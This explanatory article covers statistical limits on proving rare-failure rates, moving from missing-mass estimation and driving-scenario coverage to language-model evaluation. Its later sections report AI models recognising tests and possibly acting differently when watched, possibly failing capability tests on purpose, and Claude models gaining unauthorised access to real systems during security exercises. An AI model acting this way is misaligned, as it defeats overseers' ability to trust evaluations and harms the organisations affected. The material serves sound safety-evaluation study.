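For the 10,000 recordings and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 9.2 percentage points, so the upper bound is 9.6 per cent, 24 times the estimate. Because the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 85 million recordings.

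*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes later improvements on this result. One of the bounds from Ben-Hamou and colleagues also uses the number of categories seen. If the carmaker has seen 200, the upper bound falls to about 1.3 per cent. But some looseness is unavoidable in a rule that must work for every distribution. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61/$n$. Here, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate.

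The carmaker can get a tighter bound by fixing the list of categories and then collecting a second batch. Each new recording either falls into a listed category or does not, so the ordinary binomial calculation applies. If 40 of 10,000 new recordings fall outside the list, the 95 per cent upper bound on the missing mass is 0.52 per cent. If none do, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03 per cent.

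Very small missing masses remain hard to estimate from the original recordings alone. Suppose every category is common except one, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In about 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 recordings, the rare category does not appear, and the estimate is zero when the missing mass is 0.01 per cent. In another 37 per cent, it appears exactly once, and the estimate is 0.01 per cent when nothing is missing. The estimate is right on average but wrong in about three samples out of four. Ben-Hamou and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can achieve good relative accuracy for every distribution.

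### From missing mass to a safety claim

Let $Q(c)$ be the probability of category $c$ in use, and $f(c)$ the chance that the car fails in it. The total failure probability has one part from the categories seen and another from the rest:

$$p = \sum_{\text{seen}} Q(c)f(c) + \sum_{\text{unseen}} Q(c)f(c) \le \sum_{\text{seen}} Q(c)f(c) + M_0.$$

The inequality holds because the car's failure probability in the unseen categories is at most 100 per cent. Even if the car never fails in a category on the list, a missing mass of 0.4 per cent allows an overall failure probability of up to 0.4 per cent, which is 4,000 times too high for a claim of one failure in a million.

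To support that claim, the carmaker would also have to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 4,000 of the unlisted situations. By the rule of three, this takes 12,000 such situations without a failure. Since they make up one scenario in 250, the car would have to go through 3 million scenarios, as many as a direct test of the original claim would take. The carmaker can drive less only if it has other evidence about unlisted situations, for example that the car brakes for any obstacle.

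If the car itself went through the 10,000 recorded scenarios without failing, the rule of three would already put its failure probability below 0.03 per cent. The missing mass is therefore most useful when other vehicles made the recordings and the new car has faced the listed categories only in a simulator or on a test track.

Software testers use the same estimate. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. The "species" are kinds of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code. If no input has caused a failure, Böhme uses $f_1/n$ as an upper bound on the share of inputs that would. But each input is also a trial, so the rule of three gives a 95 per cent bound of $3/n$, which is lower than $f_1/n$ when more than three species have appeared exactly once. When fewer than three have, $f_1/n$ is lower,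 but it can reach zero while a common species still contains a rare fault. $f_1/n$ is more useful for planning, because its inverse, $n/f_1$, is the number of inputs the tester can expect to run before the next new behaviour.

More recording reduces the missing mass, but perhaps very slowly. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, where many rare categories together have substantial probability, results from Ben-Hamou and colleagues imply that the missing mass falls roughly as $n^{-(1-\alpha)}$. The share of known categories seen only once is an estimate of $\alpha$. The carmaker saw 40 of its 200 known categories only once, so the estimate is 0.2, and reducing the missing mass from 0.4 per cent to one in a million would take about 320 million recordings. If it had seen only 80 categories, 40 of them once, the estimate would be 0.5 and the reduction would take about 160 billion recordings.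 Extrapolating this far is speculative, but these figures illustrate a warning in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazards.

### Finer categories, larger missing mass

The carmaker could have made the missing mass almost any size by choosing different categories. If it sorts the recordings only into "day" and "night", nothing is missing. If it describes every position to the nearest millimetre, each recording is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. For equally common categories, the expected result after 10,000 recordings is:

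| Number of categories | Average recordings per category | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Coarse categories move uncertainty from the unseen part of the failure probability to the seen part, without making the car any safer. If "pedestrian crosses" is a single category, a few successful tests in daylight are weak evidence about $f(c)$, because the category also includes people in dark coats at night. With fine categories, a successful test is stronger evidence about its own category, but many more categories have no recordings.

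*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces categories with a distance between observations. The estimate is then the share of observations further than $r$ from all the others, so the analyst has to choose $r$ instead of the categories.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define blind-spot mass as the total probability of states seen fewer than $\tau$ times. They measured it using data from motion sensors that two people wore during everyday activities. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose at each step. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states seen fewer than five times.

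Pal and colleagues infer that most of these conditions are "effectively 'unseen'", but a model would not necessarily fail in them. A model that recognises walking with the sensor at two angles may well recognise it at an angle in between. The calculations also used each state's share of the recordings as its true probability, which assigns zero probability to states that never appeared. The 95 per cent therefore shows how thinly the data are spread over the known states, and is not an estimate of the missing mass.

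### Waiting for a hypothetical category

Testers can estimate how long they would have to record before a missing category would probably have appeared, instead of estimating the missing mass. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem. The classic version is to work out how many football stickers a collector must buy to complete an album when each sticker is a random draw.

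Hauer and colleagues start with the share of each known category in the recordings. They add one hypothetical category with an assumed probability, $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws categories at random until every one has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required number of recordings is the number by which a chosen fraction of the runs, such as 95 per cent, have completed the collection. Some of their results are:

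| Known categories | Probability of the rarest known category | Assumed $p_{\text{new}}$ | Recordings needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 2,991 |
| 45 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3,001 |
| 45 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 30,312 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 46,007 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 299,600 |

When the hypothetical category is much rarer than all the others, the answer is close to $3/p_{\text{new}}$, which is the rule of three again. The simulation adds information beyond this rule only when some known categories are at least as rare as the hypothetical one, as in the fourth row.

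In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recordings in 45 categories. Since 46,561 recordings are enough for a $p_{\text{new}}$ of 0.0001 at 99 per cent, they conclude with 99 per cent probability that no category at least that common is missing. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the recordings would very probably include any given category that common. If the roads had 100 categories with a probability of 0.0001 each, 50,000 recordings would have a 49 per cent chance of missing at least one.

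The result also depends on $p_{\text{new}}$, which the testers have to assume. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is 0.00001, the same 50,000 recordings are only a tenth of what they need. Hauer and colleagues say that a suitable value is hard to choose in advance, but the testers can derive an upper limit from the safety claim. If the claim is one failure in a million and nothing is known about the missing category, that limit is one in a million, which requires about 3 million recordings. Hauer and colleagues also point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in mountains.

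### The same motorway in 64 or 253 categories

Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known categories hardly affected the result, but three of their four distributions were invented. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues repeated the calculation with drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios, each with up to nine vehicles, and kept 4,217 more for testing. The network sorted the scenarios into a catalogue whose size the researchers set in advance at 64, 128 or 256 categories. It used every category in the two smaller catalogues and 253 in the largest.

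| Categories used | Recordings needed if $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.001 | If $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.0001 | If $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a $p_{\text{new}}$ of 0.001, the 9,841 training scenarios are more than enough with 64 categories but only a third of the number needed with 128. These figures are approximate because the researchers ran only 100,000 simulations, and the planned accuracy would have required trillions.

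Roßberg and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier finding. The two results are compatible if the number of recordings needed depends on the rarest category rather than on the number of categories. A category seen once in 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and collecting it again with 95 per cent probability takes about 29,500 recordings. This is close to the 29,986 for 128 categories, which suggests that the finer catalogue contained such a category. The fourth row of the previous table shows the same effect. One sighting is enough to list a category, so the need to collect it again is an artefact of the method. But the Good-Turing estimate counts categories seen once, so they do indicate that others may be missing.

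Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about real traffic. The researchers balanced the data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes were about equally common, whereas on a motorway most vehicles keep their lane most of the time. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest entry in its catalogue, so a completely new kind of scenario would be counted as an existing one.

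Scenarios within a category were more alike in the finer catalogues. On the test data, the average entropy of the vehicle's next manoeuvre within a category fell from 0.56 bits with 64 categories to 0.35 with 253. However, the network's accuracy in predicting that manoeuvre stayed between about 85 and 90 per cent. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to decide how many categories are best.

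### Coverage and completeness

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used the same motorway recordings to measure coverage, which they distinguish from completeness. Coverage is how fully the collected scenarios address either the operational design domain or everything that happens in the driving data. Completeness concerns whether relevant details are missing, such as the path of a vehicle that the sensors did not record. Such details can be missing even when coverage is high.

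They treated 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car under study and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead. They also used 18 tags for the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. If $N(L,C)$ is the number of scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, the tag-based coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\big(n, N(L,C)\big),$$

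where $|\mathcal{L}|$ and $|\mathcal{C}|$ are the numbers of tags and categories. The score is 100 per cent if every tag occurs at least $n$ times in every category.

The motorway data scored 100 per cent for $n$ = 10 but less than 100 per cent for $n$ = 100, because the rarest of the 180 combinations occurred only 12 times. None of the tags describes weather, light or the road surface, so the perfect score does not show whether the data cover rain or darkness.

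A second measure is the share of the recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75 per cent. In the remaining time, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a single category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised the score to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that two very general categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would also give 100 per cent. Scenarios that the software detects by mistake can also raise the score.

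Their third measure, which is harder to satisfy with vague categories, checks whether each nearby vehicle plays a main part in at least one scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was complete up to 10 metres but not up to 15. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be within 15 metres, and it has no main part in any of the ten categories. Testers can use a gap like this to see which category they might add. But each added category also creates 18 more combinations for the tag-based measure, many of which may be rare, so improving the third score can lower the tag-based one.

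*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automates the labelling with a small neural network that checks driving scenes against a fixed list of 95 conflict types. This makes coverage easier to measure, but the list comes from a study of human drivers, so it may omit conflicts that only automated cars cause. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work.

### Whether the mix matches

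A suite of test scenarios can have high coverage but contain the categories in the wrong proportions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues at the University of Warwick propose measuring this by comparing the suite with an uncertain estimate of the operational profile. Their example has five factors with two levels each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which give $2^5 = 32$ joint categories, such as adverse weather on an urban road at night in heavy traffic at more than 50 km/h. The suite consists of 1,600 synthetic scenarios, with difficult conditions deliberately more common than in the assumed profile.

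To estimate the profile, the analyst starts with a prior guess $y_c$ for the share of each category and a prior strength $n_0$, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After $n$ real observations, of which $k_c$ fall in category $c$, the expected share is

$$\theta_c = \frac{n_0\,y_c + k_c}{n_0+n}.$$

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let $n_0$ range from 5 to 20 instead of choosing one value, a simple use of imprecise probability. They then calculate the total variation distance between these shares and the suite's shares, $\pi_c$:

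$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|\pi_c-\theta_c|.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any group of categories. The resulting interval is 0.0011 to 0.0045, and the paper concludes that the suite is highly representative.

That is surprisingly close for a suite designed to differ from the profile. In the paper's inputs, adverse weather makes up 30 per cent of the assumed profile but about 38 per cent of the suite, so they are at least 0.08 apart. Most likely, the suite's own 1,600 counts also served as the real observations. A prior worth 5 to 20 observations would then hardly move the estimated profile away from the suite. The reported distances fit this explanation, since they grow almost exactly in proportion to the prior's weight, $n_0/(n_0+1600)$. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but doesn't test whether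 a suite matches independent data.

With independent data, chance alone would produce some distance. If the suite matched the profile perfectly and all 32 categories were equally common, an estimate from 100 road observations would still differ from the suite by about 0.22 on average, and one from 10,000 by about 0.02. Ten two-level factors would create 1,024 categories and raise the average distance for 10,000 observations to 0.13. Merging categories can only reduce the distance, so a coarser division makes any suite look more representative. The Warwick interval reflects doubt about the strength of the prior but not this chance variation.

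The distance also limits what test results can support. If the car's failure probability within each category is the same in the tests as in use, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{suite}} + D.$$

With a distance of 0.0045, a car that never failed in the suite's conditions could still fail with a probability of 0.45 per cent in use. Reweighting the results, as in importance sampling, can correct for known differences between categories but not for a mismatch within a category. For example, a suite could contain the right share of night-time encounters on urban roads but include only well-lit streets.

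## What do these limits mean for tests of language models?

A test set for a language model can differ from real use, just as a suite of night drives can include only well-lit streets. A language model is the software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. It takes a text, called a prompt, and builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random. A trial is one answer to one prompt, and a failure might be an answer that explains how to make a poison.

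Testers usually report the share of answers that fail. That share is uncertain because the model may answer the same prompt differently next time, because another sample of similar prompts might have been easier or harder, and because people may send quite different prompts in real use.

### Answers, prompts and use

Let $x$ be the probability that the model fails on a given prompt. The testers draw $n$ prompts at random from a large pool and collect $K$ answers to each. If $\hat p$ is the share of all $nK$ answers that fail, the law of total variance gives

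$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{nK}.$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(x)/n$ comes from differences between prompts, and the other term comes from random variation between answers to the same prompt. Only the term for variation between answers shrinks as $K$ grows.

If the pool does not match real use, $\hat p$ also has a fixed error. Let $\mu_{\text{pool}}$ be the average failure probability over the pool and $\mu_{\text{use}}$ the average in use. The mean squared error of $\hat p$ as an estimate of $\mu_{\text{use}}$ is

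$$(\mu_{\text{pool}}-\mu_{\text{use}})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p),$$

and neither $n$ nor $K$ affects the squared difference.

In an illustrative pool, the model fails half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure probability is 5 per cent, with $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ = 0.0225 and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ = 0.025. The last column of the table shows the case where the risky prompts make up a fifth of real use, so the true average is 10 per cent.

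| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) | Typical error if risky prompts are twice as common in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.97 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 5.0 |

Collecting 100 answers per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error by less than a third. Collecting one answer to each of 5,000 prompts works much better than collecting ten answers to each of 500, but neither does much to reduce the mismatch between the test prompts and real use.

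For a known prompt and known $x$, the variation between answers is aleatoric. The error from drawing only 500 prompts is epistemic, because more prompts would reduce it. The mismatch is also epistemic, but more prompts from the same pool would not reduce it.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied this variance split to language-model tests at a time when developers seldom published error bars. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

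Miller advises against removing the variation between answers by setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, which changes the behaviour under test. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also hide failures, since a one-token answer that is harmful 10 per cent of the time at the normal setting would never be harmful at zero.

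Related prompts, like van runs from the same session, also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages in results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

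### What a score is meant to measure

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on the statistics of language model tests. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guidance, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalised accuracy). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

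With 500 prompts and 100 answers to each, the illustrative model's failure share has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points if the testers care only about those 500 prompts, and 0.67 percentage points if they want to generalise to the pool. A safety claim needs at least the larger figure, which still covers only prompts like those in the test.

The guidance also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this regression gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods. It requires more assumptions, but testers can check some of them against the data.

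The regression also shows where extra testing would help. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent when answering the same table problem repeatedly than when repeating a logic question, but their performance varied more between table problems than between logic questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic test, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table test.

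Common practice is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a separate draft about how to run automated benchmarks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Safety tests often end without a failure. After 1,000 safe answers to 1,000 random prompts, the zero-failure bound is 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts a day would fail 3 million times a day.

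In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring each prompt's probability of causing a failure. They call this probability, written $x$ above, the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both produce a safe answer in the test, even though one would cause a failure once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

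Let $q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ prompts. As in the estimation of crashes from near misses, the researchers use extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the sample. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln q(n) = A\,n^{-b},$$

and estimate $A$ and $b$ from the ten highest-risk prompts. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line, which they fit by ordinary regression. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln q$ by the same factor.

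In a made-up test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 might have an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 might have one above 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with every further factor of ten:

| Number of prompts | $-\ln q$ | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
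| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The forecast depends on a few extreme prompts. If the measured value for 1,000 prompts had been 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. A tenfold change in one measurement would therefore change the forecast fiftyfold. Fitting a line to ten prompts reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their results are still sensitive to the particular sample.

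Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers per prompt. For most of their experiments, the researchers instead chose one harmful sentence and calculated the model's chance of producing it from the token probabilities. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other way of wording the same information.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Every prompt was an attempt to get instructions for making the substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested versions of Claude from 2024.

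The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, because the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts in the sample and not just the riskiest, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates in a safety test because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

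The methods differed more when the researchers forecast how common the especially risky prompts would be. The new method's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the bell curve's by a factor of at least 2,000. A small error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in how often prompts pass a given threshold.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword specific to each substance. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

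Jones and colleagues also tested 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that developers use to give a model a role, such as health adviser. The model then answered two-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as resisting being shut down. In samples where no system prompt had made the bad option more likely than the other, the forecast of the bad option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The advantage is modest, and they caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

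A developer may care less about the worst prompt than about whether any answer at all will be harmful. For $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $x_1$ to $x_n$, and one answer to each, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-x_i).$$

If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent, even though no single prompt stands out as dangerous. Forecasts of this kind of total risk from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, with errors averaged on a logarithmic scale.

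None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 5,000, and most stayed below 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would be a factor of a million. The researchers expect the method to extend that far, but checking would require the data that the forecast is meant to replace. The formula also has no ceiling below 100 per cent, so any upward trend in the sample leads to a forecast of near-certain success if $n$ is large enough. This would exaggerate the risk from a model that does have such a ceiling. The method would also understate the risk from a model that behaves well until it meets some unusual phrase, if no prompt in the sample comes close to containing that phrase.

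### Users who adapt and models that change

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts a model receives in use. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but point out that attackers may adjust their prompts to the model and that people find new uses as models improve.

Adaptation also breaks the assumption that prompts are independent. In the made-up forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 60 attempts. If each prompt is tried once, this prompt adds little to the expected number of failures. But if its author posts it online and 1,000 people each try it once, it will produce about 17 harmful answers on average.

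Developers also replace models often, and a new version raises the same problem as an update to a car's software. Running both versions on the same prompts, rather than separate sets, makes the comparison more precise because some prompts are hard for both. This halves the variance of the difference, by a formula in Miller, if the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The comparison still measures the change only on prompts like those in the test.

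### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often detect from the prompt that it is being tested, and this may change its answer. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will understate its failure probability in use, even if the topics of the test prompts perfectly match those of prompts in use.

Anthropic measured whether awareness of being tested affected the choices of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, by looking at the model's internal activity as well as its words. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*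 (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

The figure measures how often recognition affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice safer or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of either. A limit can be worked out under favourable assumptions. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, and the model never fails in the 430 where recognition shaped its behaviour, the failure probability among the other 570 is 1.75 per cent, compared with 1 per cent overall.

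That correction would be tolerable only if the internal readings caught every case of recognition and the 570 transcripts contained the same mix of situations as the whole set. But the situations with the highest stakes may well look the most artificial. If the model recognised every test that gave it a chance to disable its monitoring, for example, the 570 would contain no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks such a chance is real.

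A model could also behave worse if it believes a situation is unreal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid on a system it thought was real, in which case the test would overstate the risk in ordinary use.

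A dispute over another incident shows how hard it is to separate recognition from real improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A standard 95 per cent binomial interval for the failure probability is 10 to 36 per cent. If every run used the same exercise, this is a test with $n$ = 1 and $K$ = 43, and the interval applies only to that exercise.

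XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may disappear if it came from recognizing the test. Repeating the same exercise would not distinguish between these explanations, because it would produce the same good results in either case.

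### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same difficulty arises when a developer judges a model's overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers, among other things, the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and tests of the current models. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk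 from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

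These judgements are compatible, just as a structure's failure probability can have a low average and a high upper bound. But the reviewers had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

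The advantage of the argument from limited capability is that a model unable to carry out a harmful plan is safe whatever its aims. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it relies on tests that a model could fail on purpose. The tests also need to be hard enough. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, so they no longer show the limits of the models' abilities.

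Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which Bayes' theorem can illustrate. Suppose the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 10 per cent. An unsafe model fails in 1 of 100 dangerous situations that it takes to be real, and never in those that it recognises as tests. A safe model never fails.

| Share of tests that an unsafe model would recognise | Probability that the model is unsafe after 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
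|---|---|---|
| None | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |
| 43% | 0.04% | Less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Partial recognition does little harm if the model fails to recognise a good share of the tests at random. Complete recognition makes the tests worthless, because safe and unsafe models would produce the same results. Nobody knows which row applies. The 10 per cent might consist of 9 per cent for an unsafe model that recognises no tests and 1 per cent for one that recognises them all. If so, 1,000 clean tests reduce the total to about 1.1 per cent, and it stays there however many more tests of the same kind are run.

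Monitoring real use avoids artificial prompts, but it counts only the failures it detects. Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The search for the four security incidents shows how failures can escape notice. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the incidents. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. This set came to light while the company was gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

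Dividing four by 481 million would give a poor estimate of the risk, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident and all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. The search found all four known incidents, but that is weak evidence about how many unknown ones it would miss. Even if the four were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share missed would be 53 per cent, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the wider search.

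## How do practitioners decide that they know enough?

A developer can always widen a search for incidents or drive another million kilometres, so someone has to decide when to stop. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked nine people who develop or test automated driving systems how their companies make that decision.

The nine interviewees worked for nine companies in six countries. Most of the companies were large vehicle makers, but one had fewer than a dozen staff. The interviewees' roles ranged from tester to managing director, and they had between two and twelve years' experience of automated driving. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, without fixing the categories beforehand.

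### What the interviewees described

The interviewees had no single threshold in common. Two use performance and coverage measures to decide whether to test further, and another compares the results with requirements written before the tests began. Two look for what the researchers call data saturation, when the car has driven far enough and behaved as expected throughout. One of the two described phased releases, each with a mileage target. The other found it hard to know how much road data would be enough.

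Two interviewees rely partly on engineering experience when it is unclear how much is enough, and two said that time and resources also affect how much testing gets done.

The interviewees knew several ways to add scenarios, such as extracting them from road recordings or generating them with AI. But none described an established way to tell when coverage is sufficient or when generated scenarios are realistic enough. They also had no generally effective way to define "safe enough". One interviewee writes a structured safety argument, which links each claim to its evidence, but still finds its top-level claim hard to settle.

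Data saturation is weak evidence about rare failures, because a million kilometres without a failure rules out only failure rates above about three per million kilometres.

Nine interviews are also a small sample. If the nine were a random sample of companies and none had a method for judging coverage, up to 28 per cent of all companies could have one, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample was not random, since the researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts. They did not inspect any company's test records, and because the questions were open-ended, an interviewee could have known of a method without mentioning it. Song and colleagues considered the sample reasonable for their purpose partly on a saturation argument, because the later interviews produced few new themes.

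### The ISO 21448 process

The automotive standard ISO 21448 sets out a process for deciding whether to release a system. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at night, from unknown ones. Developers have to show that the residual risk from both is acceptable.

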